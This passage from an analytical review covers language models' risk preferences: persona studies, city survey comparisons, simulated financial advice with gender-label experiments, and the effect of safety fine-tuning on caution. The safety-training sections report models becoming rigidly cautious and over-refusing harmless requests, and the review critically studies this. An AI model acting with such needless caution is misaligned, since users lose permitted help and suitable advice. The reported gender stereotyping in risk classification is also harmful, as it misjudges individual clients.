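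Simulating people's reactions to a new rule requires more than matching their answers on a questionnaire. Suppose a regulator wants to know how a cap on the largest prize would affect lottery sales. A simulation that behaved like most of the models in the St. Petersburg study could predict that people would pay more once the cap was in place. A questionnaire match is also not enough for a model that advises clients, who lose jobs, inherit money and describe risks in words, or for an agent that makes investments nobody has tested it on. In these cases, the model's choices have to change in the right direction and by a reasonable amount when circumstances change, though it needn't think like a person.

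*XChoice (2026)* fits the same decision model to people and language models and compares the weights each gives to the relevant factors, instead of counting matching answers. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes (2026)* separates perceived risk from how a chooser acts on that perception, and uses parallel experiments with people. The separation is useful, since a language model may turn down an investment either because it is risk-averse or because it overestimated the chance of a loss. In the second case, it needs better information, and changing its risk preference would leave the error in place. Fitted weights also need testing on new choices, because a formula can fit one set of gambles well and still give a λ of 0.010.

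## Predicting the risk preferences of particular people

A language model's default, the choice it makes when the prompt describes nobody in particular, reveals little about how well the model can predict what a described person would choose. Similarly, an adviser who keeps all her own money in a savings account may know that a client would rather own shares. A model needs to predict such choices well if it is to advise clients or stand in for survey participants.

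A model's default risk preferences can still suit some people by accident. Hartley, Hamill and colleagues report in *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* that most of the models they investigated were risk-neutral, so they would poorly represent the two thirds of Holt and Laury's participants who were risk-averse. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite a study in *AI Financial Advice* by Fedyk and colleagues, in which models' preferences among investments resembled those of younger people with high incomes. Such a model could give a young, well-paid lawyer an answer she likes without using any information it has about her.

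A test of prediction has to vary the person the model is asked about and check that its answer changes by the right amount. The answer may hardly change because the model stays close to its default, or change far too much because the model treats a weak tendency in a group as a fact about every member.

### Four hundred invented investors

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, on 400 personas. A larger model, Qwen 2.5 72B, wrote the personas by reading financial questions and inferring what kind of person might ask them. The personas are half men and half women, with 100 in each decade of age from the twenties to the fifties. One of them, Hassan, is a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who hikes in the desert, practises calligraphy and is interested in day trading.

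Liu and colleagues gave the models three tasks of increasing difficulty. The models first classified each persona as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They then played the persona and split a one-month investment of $10 between a fund that tracks large American companies and a ten-year US Treasury note. The prompt included the historical returns of both. Finally, still in character, the models compared gambles with sure amounts, and Liu and colleagues fitted prospect theory to the answers.

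| | Llama 3 8B, men | Llama 3 8B, women | OLMo 2 7B, men | OLMo 2 7B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Classified as risk-neutral | 31.5% | 1.5% | 18% | 5.5% |
| Classified as risk-loving | 44% | 4% | 66% | 4.5% |
| Average stake in shares, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Exponent on gains | 1.218 | 1.219 | 1.005 | 1.005 |
| Exponent on losses | 1.121 | 1.120 | 0.997 | 0.995 |
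| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.516 | 0.491 | 1.028 | 1.038 |

The gap between men and women is very large in the classification, modest in the investment task and close to zero in the fitted parameters. Llama 3 8B classified nearly every woman as risk-averse, but put just over half of their money in shares when it played the same women in the investment task. Age had a similar but weaker effect. Llama classified 54% of personas in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties as risk-averse, and its average stake in shares fell from $6.51 to $4.31. OLMo's average stake fell only from $6.97 to $6.40.

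Liu and colleagues conclude that the models handle simple questions about a persona sensibly but fail at complex ones, because people of different ages and genders should have different parameters. The parameters suggest that each model's default preferences persist when it plays a persona. Llama's exponent on gains is about 1.22 for both men and women and OLMo's is about 1.005, so the exponent varies far more between models than between personas. Both models are far from the medians for Tversky and Kahneman's students, which were 0.88 for the exponent and 2.25 for λ, and Llama even gives losses less weight than gains.

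There is a problem with the fitting, however. In one gamble, the persona had a 30% chance of $200 and a 70% chance of $100, and had to accept or reject seven sure amounts between $100 and $200. The sure amount at which the model switches from accepting to rejecting gives its certainty equivalent. Liu and colleagues then chose the parameters that bring a "theoretical certainty equivalent" as close to this as possible, and they print its formula as

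v(x₁)w(p₁) + v(x₂)w(p₂)

where v is the value function and w the weighting function. But this sum is a utility, not an amount of money. To get the certainty equivalent, one has to find the sure amount that has the same utility. With the students' median parameters, the sum for this gamble is about 64, and read as dollars it would mean that someone values at $64 a gamble that can't pay less than $100. The conversion, with the probability weights from the 1992 version of the theory, gives about $131.

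If the estimates came from the formula as printed, the formula would also have made them closer together. Ignoring probability distortion, a risk-neutral chooser who values this gamble at its average of $130 would get an exponent of 1, and a cautious one who values it at $120 would get 0.984. A correct fit would give the cautious chooser a CRRA coefficient of about 1.5, which is more risk-averse than almost anyone on Holt and Laury's list at low stakes. Small differences in the table could therefore correspond to noticeable differences in choices. Even so, the gap between Llama's men and women would change the value of this gamble by less than a dollar. The age gap might matter more, because the fall in Llama's exponent from 1.222 in the twenties to 1.215 in the fifties would by itself lower the gamble's value by about $5.

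### How much men and women really differ

Because the personas don't represent real people, the results can be checked only against what is known about groups. Liu and colleagues note that their classifications match the direction of earlier findings, with women and older people more cautious, but they don't compare the sizes of the differences.

The human gender difference is small. Byrnes, Miller and Schafer (1999), a meta-analysis of 150 studies that Liu and colleagues cite, found that men took more risks than women by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. If risk preferences are normally distributed, Llama's gap between 24.5% and 94.5% corresponds to about 2.3 standard deviations, as does OLMo's gap between 16% and 90%. Llama classified 59.5% of all the personas as risk-averse. With the same overall share and a gender difference of 0.13 standard deviations, it would have classified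 about 57% of the men and 62% of the women as risk-averse.

Noise in the human studies can't explain a discrepancy this large. Even if every study had used measures as unreliable as the behavioural tasks that Bagaïni and colleagues reviewed, which had a reliability of 0.25, the true difference would be about twice the observed one, or 0.26 standard deviations. That is about a ninth of the models' figure.

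A model can be right about the direction of a group difference and still stereotype people, if it relies on group membership much more than the evidence supports. With a difference of 0.13 standard deviations, a randomly chosen woman is more risk-averse than a randomly chosen man about 54% of the time, but the models' classifications imply about 95%. A broker who relied on them would give cautious portfolios to many women who would rather own shares, and would misjudge many men too. The error can also spread, because Liu and colleagues later used labels from the same question as training targets.

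It isn't clear which model introduced the stereotype. Hassan's description mentions day trading as well as his sex, and if Qwen gave more of the men such hobbies and more of the women careful habits, Llama and OLMo could have responded only to those details, not to gender. Changing "he" to "she" in otherwise identical descriptions would show which explanation is right, but Liu and colleagues didn't try this.

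The small difference between men and women also casts doubt on the supposed failure in the gambling task. If they differ by 0.13 standard deviations, their average parameters should be nearly the same, and a model that produced a large gap would be wrong. A meta-analysis by Mata and colleagues (2011) also found that younger and older adults took similar risks in most tasks that stated the odds, as these gambles do, although people say in surveys that they are less willing to take risks as they get older. The models' mistake in the gambling task is more likely the parameters they gave everyone than the lack of differences between groups.

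The published version, by Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), adds the Risk Disparity Score, a metric that helps assess whether a model's answers suit the persona. It reaches the same overall conclusion, that models do reasonably well in simple settings and worse in complex ones. But such a score requires a standard for what suits each persona, and an invented person has made no choices that could provide one. For Hassan, we know at best how cautious 28-year-old software engineers are on average.

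### Real answers from four cities

*Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares models' predictions with people's real choices. The choices came from surveys in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing, in which participants chose between pairs of lotteries. Song and colleagues gave two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o (a conversational model) and o1-mini (an early reasoning model), each participant's age, gender, education, income and city, and asked them to answer as that person. Each model answered every question three times, and the researchers kept the majority answer. The table shows the average CRRA coefficients (r) they estimated from the people's choices and from the models' predictions. A higher r means more risk aversion.

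| City | People surveyed | r, people | r, GPT-4o | r, o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 64 | 0.420 | 1.387 | 0.641 |
| Hong Kong | 997 | 0.765 | 1.620 | 0.509 |
| Dhaka | 101 | 0.310 | 0.825 | 0.802 |
| Nanjing | 145 | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.229 |

GPT-4o predicted too much caution everywhere, and in Sydney and Hong Kong the error is large enough to change most choices. The Sydney survey offered an even chance of 20 or 0.5, which pays 10.25 on average, against sure payments of 8, 6 and 4. Someone with the real average coefficient would value the gamble at about 7.3 and take it over 6 or 4. Someone with the coefficient o1-mini predicted would value it at about 5.6 and take it only over 4. Someone with the coefficient GPT-4o predicted would value it at about 1.7 and choose all three sure payments over it.

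o1-mini's predictions were closer in every city, though barely so in Dhaka. The paper's summary describes both models as more risk-averse than people, but in Hong Kong, which has by far the largest sample, o1-mini predicted less risk aversion than people showed.

A model's default risk preference seems to affect these predictions too. For the same people in Hong Kong, the two models' predictions differ by 1.1, while the real averages of the four cities differ by at most 0.64. The distributions of predicted coefficients also had much the same shape in every city, whereas the real distributions varied and in places nearly had two peaks. Song and colleagues describe this as a generic, "one-size-fits-all" risk attitude.

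A model can estimate the level of risk aversion fairly accurately and still get the differences between groups wrong. The Sydney and Hong Kong surveys used the same nine lotteries, but the payoffs were numerically a hundred times larger in Hong Kong. People in Hong Kong were more risk-averse. GPT-4o predicted this difference, although its estimates were far too high in both cities. o1-mini had smaller errors but predicted the opposite difference. The other two surveys used different lotteries, so their coefficients partly reflect the task.

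The predictions from o1-mini were least accurate for Dhaka, where all the participants were male taxi drivers without a degree. Song and colleagues suggest that this lack of variety hurt the predictions, but a uniform group should be easier to describe. A more likely reason is that the prompt left out the men's occupation, which was the one fact that set them apart.

The study also doesn't show how well either model predicts an individual. Song and colleagues calculated each participant's coefficient from age, gender, education and income, using the average effect of each in the survey. Two people who match on all four therefore get the same coefficient, even if one always gambled and the other never did. The paper doesn't report how many individual choices the models predicted correctly, which would be more useful to an adviser.

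Translating the prompt into Chinese made the predictions worse for both Chinese cities, although most of the original data came from surveys in Chinese. GPT-4o's coefficient for Nanjing rose from 0.357 to 0.951, while the coefficients in the other three comparisons moved by about 0.12 or less. On Holt and Laury's list, which the Nanjing survey used, the real average corresponds to four safe choices, GPT-4o's prediction from the English prompt to five and its prediction from the Chinese prompt to seven. Song and colleagues suspect that training mostly on English text is the cause, which is plausible but hard to establish from one large change.

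### Whether models expect people to be too rational

A model might also mispredict people's choices by overestimating how rational they are. *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024) compared a large set of human choices between gambles with predictions from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. The predictions followed expected value more closely than the choices did. The paper adds that people tend to make the same assumption when they interpret one another's choices, so the models may have learned a common human belief about behaviour.

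Song and colleagues' results differ. They prompted the models to focus on "comparing the differences in expected values", which should have encouraged predictions close to risk neutrality. In Sydney, someone who cared only about expected value would have gambled in eight of the nine questions. But GPT-4o predicted that people would be more cautious than they were, and o1-mini did the same everywhere except Hong Kong.

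These findings are compatible if models can make both mistakes. When a prompt contains only a gamble, the model has little to use except the arithmetic. When the prompt also gives a person's age, income and city, the model may draw on what it has read about how cautious such people are, and exaggerate their caution. No experiment has yet compared the two kinds of prompt on the same people, so this explanation is a guess. But a single adjustment towards more or less caution can't correct a model's predictions, because the direction of the error depends on the model and the group.

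### Scoring investors

Banks and brokers often turn a client's answers about income, goals and attitudes into a risk score that determines which investments they offer. *Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) tested whether models can produce such scores, using profiles that reflect real users and differ in attributes such as country and gender. The models included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral. Some came close to the expected scores for low-risk and medium-risk profiles, but none was consistent across regions and demographic groups. GPT-4o, for example, gave higher scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles.

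Using a person's country is sometimes appropriate. A researcher predicting average answers in Hong Kong and Nanjing needs a model that distinguishes between the two cities, because the real averages differ. But an investor's score is supposed to depend on her own circumstances and answers. If a model scores two clients differently when only their countries differ, it is using a guess about people in each country instead of information about the client. *Evaluating AI for Finance* describes this as a violation of AI and finance regulations.

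### Advice in response to people's own prompts

In all of these studies, researchers wrote the prompts and decided what the model would learn about each person, whereas real users decide that themselves. They may mention a mortgage but not their age, or ask about certificates of deposit because they have never considered anything else. Choukhmane and colleagues therefore recruited 1,000 American adults and asked them to write three messages to an AI adviser, one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. They kept 952 people after removing those whose messages seemed machine-written or too vague.

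Choukhmane and colleagues simulated 1,000 lives from the age of 22 to see the cumulative effect of following the advice. In each simulated year, the program picks a prompt written by a real person of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in it with those of the simulated person. GPT-5.2 answers in at most 200 words. A smaller model, GPT-5 Mini, converts the answer into amounts to spend and to hold in bonds, diversified share funds, individual shares and other risky assets. The simulation then draws investment returns, pay rises and job losses at random.

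GPT-5.2 also has a default in this setting. It recommended holding around 65% of savings in shares on average, with the proportion falling after age 45. The participants held around 30%, and a third of them owned no shares at all, so the advice evidently wasn't an attempt to reproduce what people already do. A standard economic model of saving over a lifetime fits the advice best with a CRRA coefficient of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 5.3 for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. These coefficients describe risks to a person's entire spending, so they can't be compared with those from the four cities, which describe risks to lottery winnings.

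The advice also depended on who wrote the prompts. Choukhmane and colleagues repeated the simulation with prompts from one group at a time, keeping the random events the same.

| Prompts written by | Wealth at 60 | Average share of wealth in equities, ages 22 to 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | $60,000 (4.1%) lower | 2.94 percentage points lower |
| People with a wrong answer on a five-question financial literacy test, compared with those who had none | $46,000 (4.1%) lower | 1.64 points lower |
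| People who had not used AI for financial advice, compared with those who had | $100,000 (5.7%) lower | 0.43 points apart |

Only the first two gaps come mainly from risk. Men and women received nearly the same advice about saving, so the difference in wealth comes mostly from the smaller proportion in shares. The gap between people with and without experience of AI advice is the largest of the three, but it arises because the model recommended that people without that experience save less.

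### Separating the wording from the label

The gender gap could arise because men and women write different prompts, or because GPT-5.2 treats them differently when it knows which is which. This is the question that Liu and colleagues' personas couldn't answer. Choukhmane and colleagues took the 83% of prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some prompts by women now carried a male label and some by men a female one. They then estimated

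change in share of diversified funds = a × (a woman wrote the prompt) + b × (the prompt has a female label) + an average for people of similar age, income and employment + error

Because the labels are random, b measures how the model responds to the label when the rest of the prompt stays the same, and a measures the effect of what men and women write when the label stays the same. The estimates were −0.96 percentage points for a and −0.54 for b, each with a standard error of 0.15. They add up to a gap of 1.50 points, about two thirds of it from the wording and one third from the label, though a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests the label's share could be anywhere between about a fifth and a half.

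These fractions don't apply to the 2.94-point gap in the table or the $60,000, because the 1.50 points are the effect of one prompt in one year, while the figures in the table build up over a working life. The experiment also leaves out the prompts that revealed the writer's gender, and an explicit "I am a woman" may not have the same effect as a passing mention of a husband.

The gender label had no effect on how much the model recommended putting into individual shares, cryptocurrency and similar assets. The small gender gap there came entirely from the wording of the prompts. Race labels had almost no effect on any of the recommendations, and the differences between the prompts of Black, white and Asian participants were mostly smaller than those between men and women.

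Recommendations can reasonably depend on how people word their questions. Men wrote more about shares and investment strategies, while women more often mentioned debt and safe places to keep money. According to an MIT Sloan (2026) press release about an earlier draft, women used words such as "family" and "grocery" more often, while men more often used "crypto" and "growth". A good adviser should take it into account if someone asks about safe savings because she dislikes risk, but the same advice can needlessly leave her poorer if she asks because nobody has ever told her about share funds. The study can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't compare the recommendations with a separate measure of each person's risk preference.

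The label is harder to defend, since it gives the model no information about the person except her gender. Its effect is at least in proportion to the weak human tendency, unlike the classifications by Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. It is also small compared with the model's randomness. When Choukhmane and colleagues sent the same prompt five times, the recommended share of equities typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points, about twelve times the effect of the label. A woman who asks once is much more likely to get unsuitable advice by chance than because of her gender. But chance variation averages out over many users and years, while the label's effect remains because it is always in the same direction.

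Other models may show a similar gap. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Foltyn and Olsson (2026), who wrote scenarios for 33 models and found that the models recommended an equity share that was on average 1.8 percentage points lower for women than for men. Human advisers also treat men and women differently, partly because their clients ask for different things.

Models' recommendations change when people describe their risk preferences. In Choukhmane and colleagues' simulation, mentioning risk preferences in a prompt lowered the recommended share of equities by 2.1 points, about four times the effect of the gender label, presumably because most people who bring up risk want less of it. They also cite Rumpf and colleagues (2026), who found that stated risk preferences affected models' portfolio recommendations more than human advisers'. About 40% of the participants mentioned their risk preference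 when they asked how to invest. The model could have asked the rest about theirs, but the simulation allowed only one reply to each prompt, so it had to make a recommendation without this information.

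## How training for helpfulness and harmlessness changes risk-taking

When a user says nothing about risk, a model uses a default attitude to risk that comes from its training. Most post-training teaches a model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and admit ignorance. Very little of it involves gambles, but it could still change how much risk a model takes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training, people compare answers and a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to write such answers. If people usually prefer answers that warn, hedge or decline, the model learns to give more of them. Because training changes weights that the model uses for every subject, a model that has learned to refuse questions about explosives may also favour a savings account over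 a share fund. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that general training of this kind doesn't encode the specific requirements of finance, so it won't necessarily correct this tendency.

*Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, describes an "alignment tax", in which post-training on human preferences lowers a model's scores on other tasks. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared base models with their post-trained versions on 1,001 choices between two lotteries, each answered by about 30 people. In about two thirds of 90 pairs of models, the post-trained version's probabilities correlated better with people's choices. In bargaining and other games with several rounds, the base version did better in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues conclude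 that post-training pulls models towards behaviour that people approve of, which is close to what people do in simple lotteries but not in long negotiations. However, the correlations don't show whether post-training makes a model more cautious.

### Fifty models and five tasks

The main evidence on caution comes from *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025), which gave 50 models, all from 2024 or earlier, five tasks and repeated each 100 times. The models described themselves as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse, and rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. In the other three tasks, they staked part of $10 in a version of Gneezy and Potters' investment task, chose from Eckel and Grossman's menu, and divided $100 between a share fund and Treasury bonds. The study also ran these three tasks with 10 and 100 times as much money.

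In the investment task, the model has a 67% chance of losing its stake and a 33% chance of winning 2.5 times the stake. The average result for each dollar is

0.33 × $2.50 − 0.67 × $1 = $0.155

so a risk-neutral chooser stakes the full $10 and gains $1.55 on average. A person with a CRRA coefficient of 0.2 would stake about $3.40, which is what GPT-4o staked on average, and a person with a coefficient of 0.5 would stake only about $1.30. Claude 3.5 Sonnet staked $9.56 on average and Gemma 2 9B staked nothing.

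The prompt is ambiguous, so a low stake isn't always a sign of risk aversion. "Win two and a half times the amount you bet" could also mean receiving $2.50 in total for each dollar staked. Each dollar would then lose 17.5 cents on average, and a risk-neutral chooser would stake nothing. The stakes chosen by OpenAI's o1-preview may reflect both interpretations. They averaged $4.10 with a standard deviation of $4.85, which is possible for stakes between $0 and $10 only if the model sometimes staked nearly everything and otherwise almost nothing.

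In the first task, 23 models mostly described themselves as risk-averse, 18 as risk-neutral and 5 as risk-loving, and 4 had no majority answer. Ouyang and colleagues argue that each model has a stable "risk persona", and the ranking of the models stayed fairly similar when the stakes rose. Results were less consistent across tasks. Zephyr 7B described itself as risk-averse 99% of the time, but rated its willingness to take risks at 8.1, the highest of all 50 models. Gemini 1.5 Pro always described itself as risk-averse, but put 70% of its money in shares.

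Ouyang and colleagues then compared the models' risk-taking with a safety ranking from the company Enkrypt AI. More cautious models tended to rank as safer, but the relationship was weak. A model's position in one ranking accounted for only 8% to 9% of the variation in the other, for both the willingness question and the choice between shares and bonds. In the paper's own example, GPT-4 Turbo ranks as safer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and was more cautious in three tasks, but it staked more in the investment task. Its self-descriptions were also always risk-neutral, while those of GPT-3.5 Turbo were usually risk-averse.

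### What 178 training examples changed

A correlation across models can't show that safety training causes caution, because the models differ in many other ways. Ouyang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned five models and compared their choices before and after. The training data consisted of 58 examples of harmless behaviour, 59 of helpful behaviour and 61 of honest behaviour. Each example pairs a user's request with a good answer and a bad one. If the user asks how to make a bomb, for instance, the good answer is a refusal.

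The five models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. The paper calls their original versions "base models", but all five had already received some post-training. The experiment therefore measures the effect of additional safety training, not the effect of turning a base model into an assistant. An earlier version of the study, *How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), reported this experiment for Mistral, which had the lowest ethics score and therefore the most room to change. The table shows the average results for the original Mistral and four fine-tuned versions.

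| Task | Original | Harmless | Helpful | Honest | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described itself as risk-averse | 39% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Willingness to take risks, 0 to 10 | 6.28 | 6.27 | 7.02 | 6.03 | 4.05 |
| Stake out of $10 | $5.65 | $3.62 | $4.71 | $3.77 | $1.05 |
| Stake out of $100 | $58.75 | $39.02 | $49.35 | $52.70 | $0 |
| Menu of gambles, 1 (safest) to 6 | 4.50 | 4.05 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
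| Shares rather than bonds, 0 to 10 | 5.84 | 5.40 | 6.92 | 6.26 | 3.49 |

The version trained on all three sets was more cautious than the original in every task. It was also trained on about three times as many examples as the other versions, so the amount of training may explain its caution better than the combination of values does. Training on a single set had mixed effects. The helpful version, for example, described itself as risk-averse but rated itself more willing to take risks than the original did, and put more money in shares.

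An ordinary risk preference doesn't easily explain that version's stakes either. A stake of $1.05 out of $10 corresponds to a CRRA coefficient of about 0.6, compared with 0.12 for the original's $5.65. A chooser with that coefficient would stake $10.50 out of $100, but the model staked nothing. An expected-utility maximiser with a smooth utility curve always stakes something on a favourable gamble, because a very small stake adds almost no risk. Strong loss aversion could justify staking nothing out of $100, but it would normally justify staking nothing out of $10 as well.

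Ouyang and colleagues estimated the overall effect with the equation

change in risk-taking = a + b × (change in ethics score) + error

where the ethics score is the percentage of harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty questions that a model answers correctly. They report that a 10% increase in the score reduces risk-taking by 2% to 8%. The 10% appears to mean ten percentage points, and the 2% to 8% are shares of a ten-point scale, not of the model's earlier level of risk-taking. In the investment task, for example, a ten-point rise in the score goes with a fall of 81 cents in the stake out of $10. The fall on Eckel and Grossman's menu is half a step, which is about 10% of a scale that runs only from 1 to 6.

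The estimate uses up to 2,500 answers for each task but only five models, so it has only five changes in ethics score. Mistral strongly influences the result because its score rose the most, by about 47 points, and its risk-taking also fell sharply. GPT-4o's score fell by about two points and its risk-taking hardly changed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what more safety training would do to a model that already had a lot of it.

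### Caution under risk-seeking instructions

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether instructions such as "You are a risk-loving agent" could undo the caution that alignment training produces. The Mistral version trained on all three sets still staked nothing in the investment task. It put 3.9 out of 10 in shares, compared with 7.2 for the original model with the same instruction. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that alignment creates a lasting bias towards caution that prompts can't easily override.

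Not all the other versions support this conclusion. The harmless version staked an average of $9.00 when told to be risk-loving and $0.10 when told to be risk-averse, a wider range than the original's $8.76 and $1.78. The honest version and the version trained on all three sets always chose option B from the menu, whatever the instruction. B is a cautious choice, but the options were always in the same order, so these models may simply have tended to answer "B".

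Standard post-training can make a model more responsive to prompts that tell it to be cautious or aggressive. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* gave models a 13-question investor questionnaire on which higher scores mean more willingness to take risks. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 21 with cautious prompts and 31 with aggressive ones. The instruction-tuned version's scores ranged from 15 to 42.

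### Forecasts of company investment

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the caution affects a practical task. The five versions of Mistral read transcripts of calls from 2015 to 2019 in which managers of large American companies discussed their results. For each part of a call, each version rated the company's planned change in capital spending from "decrease substantially" (−1) to "increase substantially" (+1). Ouyang and colleagues averaged the scores for each of 9,348 calls and checked whether these averages predicted the company's capital spending two quarters later, after allowing for current spending, cash flow, debt and other factors.

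In the table below, a t-statistic above about 2 means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the relationship. The fine-tuned versions' scores vary much less than the original model's, which inflates their coefficients. The last column corrects for this by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of the scores.

| Version of Mistral | Average score | Coefficient | t-statistic | Effect of one standard deviation |
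|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.124 | 0.061 | 1.7 | 0.007 |
| Harmless | 0.050 | 0.452 | 3.9 | 0.020 |
| Helpful | 0.043 | 0.403 | 4.2 | 0.021 |
| Honest | 0.009 | 0.535 | 2.8 | 0.014 |
| All three | 0.001 | 0.297 | 1.1 | 0.004 |

Light alignment made the scores more informative, roughly tripling the corrected effect for the harmless and helpful versions. But the practical gain is small, because the full set of predictors explained 87.3% of the variation in spending whichever version supplied the scores. Scores from the version trained on all three sets no longer predicted spending reliably. They predicted it better in calls with more words from a list of ethical terms. Ouyang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model responds to ethical language, but the list includes "correct" and "proper", which managers often use without discussing ethics.

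According to Ouyang and colleagues, heavily aligned models underestimate companies' investment plans and could therefore cause severe underinvestment. But this version's average may be near zero because it often failed to find an answer in the text, not because it forecast low spending. Most of the scores it gave were exactly zero, which can mean either "no change" or "no information is provided". The fine-tuned versions of the other four models also gave scores close to zero. One of them was GPT-4o, whose ethics score had not risen, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused the change, regardless of its effect on the model's ethics.

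### Ethics, reluctance or damage from fine-tuning

The ethics score may measure something other than ethics. Each question offers one good answer and one bad one, so guessing would get about half right. The original Mistral scored 51% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53%, although Meta had already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Scores this close to chance suggest that the models had trouble with the test itself, so some of their later improvement may come only from learning its format. For the four models other than Mistral, the reported percentages match scores calculated on the full question sets. Unless the researchers rotated which questions they held out, these models were tested on some questions they had trained on.

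A model can also score higher on safety by refusing more requests. *Position* (2025), a paper on excessive caution in health advice, cites a benchmark in which safer models were also more likely to refuse harmless requests. If a model becomes more likely to decline anything that sounds dangerous, its safety score and its caution with money could both rise without its ethical judgement improving.

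Fine-tuning may also have damaged Mistral in ways that look like caution. Ouyang and colleagues report that the models' general abilities hardly changed, but Mistral's score on a test of recognising sentiment fell from 70% to 17% and its score on riddles from 33% to 10%. They acknowledge that the change in sentiment could have made the model more pessimistic. Another of their 50 models, MopeyMule, is a variant of Llama 3 8B that its maker edited to sound gloomy. It staked $0.66 in the investment task, compared with $4.26 for the ordinary Llama 3 8B, and put 1.9 out of 10 in shares instead of 6.8. Gloominess alone may therefore produce much of the apparent risk aversion in these tasks.

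Researchers could separate these explanations by training the same model on 178 examples with no ethical content, such as recipes, and measuring its risk preference again. Ouyang and colleagues didn't do this, but they did check whether the word "risk" in the training data could explain the result, and found the word only in some of the harmlessness examples. That makes it less likely that the model learned directly from the word, but doesn't rule out a general effect of fine-tuning.

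*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) includes a somewhat closer comparison, with newer models such as Qwen 3.8 27B. Plain fine-tuning changed the models' measured risk preferences far less than training them towards a written description of a character did. So fine-tuning doesn't always cause large shifts. However, these comparisons didn't use harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty examples, and the character training was intended to change risk preferences.

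### Risk preferences at different stages of training

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* compares base models with post-trained ones more directly. The researchers found the best-fitting utility function for each of six small models and measured how many new choices between two lotteries it predicted. The table also shows the models' scores on the investor questionnaire with neutral prompts.

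| Model | Training | Best-fitting function | Choices predicted | Questionnaire score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | Epstein-Zin | 69.6% | 27.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | Epstein-Zin | 93.9% | 25.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Base | CRRA | 74.9% | 26.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | CRRA | 82.7% | 22.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Mathematics | Epstein-Zin | 73.7% | 27.8 |
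| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | Expo-power | 60.1% | 24.9 |

Both instruction-tuned models were a little more cautious on the questionnaire than their base versions, though the paper still classes all six models as average. The paper concludes that utility functions describe instruction-tuned models well but base models and those trained with RLHF poorly, yet it never identifies which of the six are the RLHF models. The DeepSeek model, which the paper describes as a reasoning model without instruction tuning, has the worst fit. Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct has the second-best fit, and the paper describes it as trained to align with human preferences, which is the purpose of RLHF. The figures therefore don't show that RLHF makes choices harder to describe.

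The paper suggests that the models with poor fits follow a more complicated decision pattern, but the test format may explain the DeepSeek result. Answers were limited to 50 tokens, and the paper notes that reasoning models often got stuck before reaching a final answer. If the limit cut off the model's reasoning, its answers may have been close to random, and no utility function can predict random choices. Base models can also be hard to test with multiple-choice questions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), the base version of Qwen 3 8B chose the same option for about 95% or more of questions, so its answers revealed little about its preferences.

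The choice of best function is also less informative than it looks. *Epstein-Zin utility* separates a person's dislike of risk from their willingness to postpone spending, but these lotteries involve no waiting. Apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, the formula then ranks lotteries by

CE = (Σ p_i x_i^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

where p_i is the probability of payoff x_i. This is the certainty equivalent of a CRRA chooser whose coefficient r equals α. The two functions should therefore favour the same lottery in every pair, but the paper reports that Epstein-Zin predicted 94% of the tuned Llama's choices and CRRA only 56%. The likely reason is technical. At the estimated α of about 3.5, the CRRA utilities of $200 and $500 differ by less than a millionth, so the fitting method could easily have missed the right coefficient.

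Another problem with comparing the two Qwen models is that six of their seven reported accuracy figures match to two decimal places. This is very unlikely for separate models and suggests a copying error. The two Llama models are therefore the only reliable pair. Llama's estimated α rose from about 0.9 in the base version to 3.5 in the tuned one, which supports the idea that post-training increases caution, although the base estimate is very uncertain. In the St. Petersburg study, tuned Qwen models showed only weak signs of greater caution.

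### Newer models and agents

Today's strongest models have gone through far more post-training than these, but they are not necessarily more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models can be closer to risk neutrality. Safety training may still make them more cautious, with reasoning training partly cancelling the effect.

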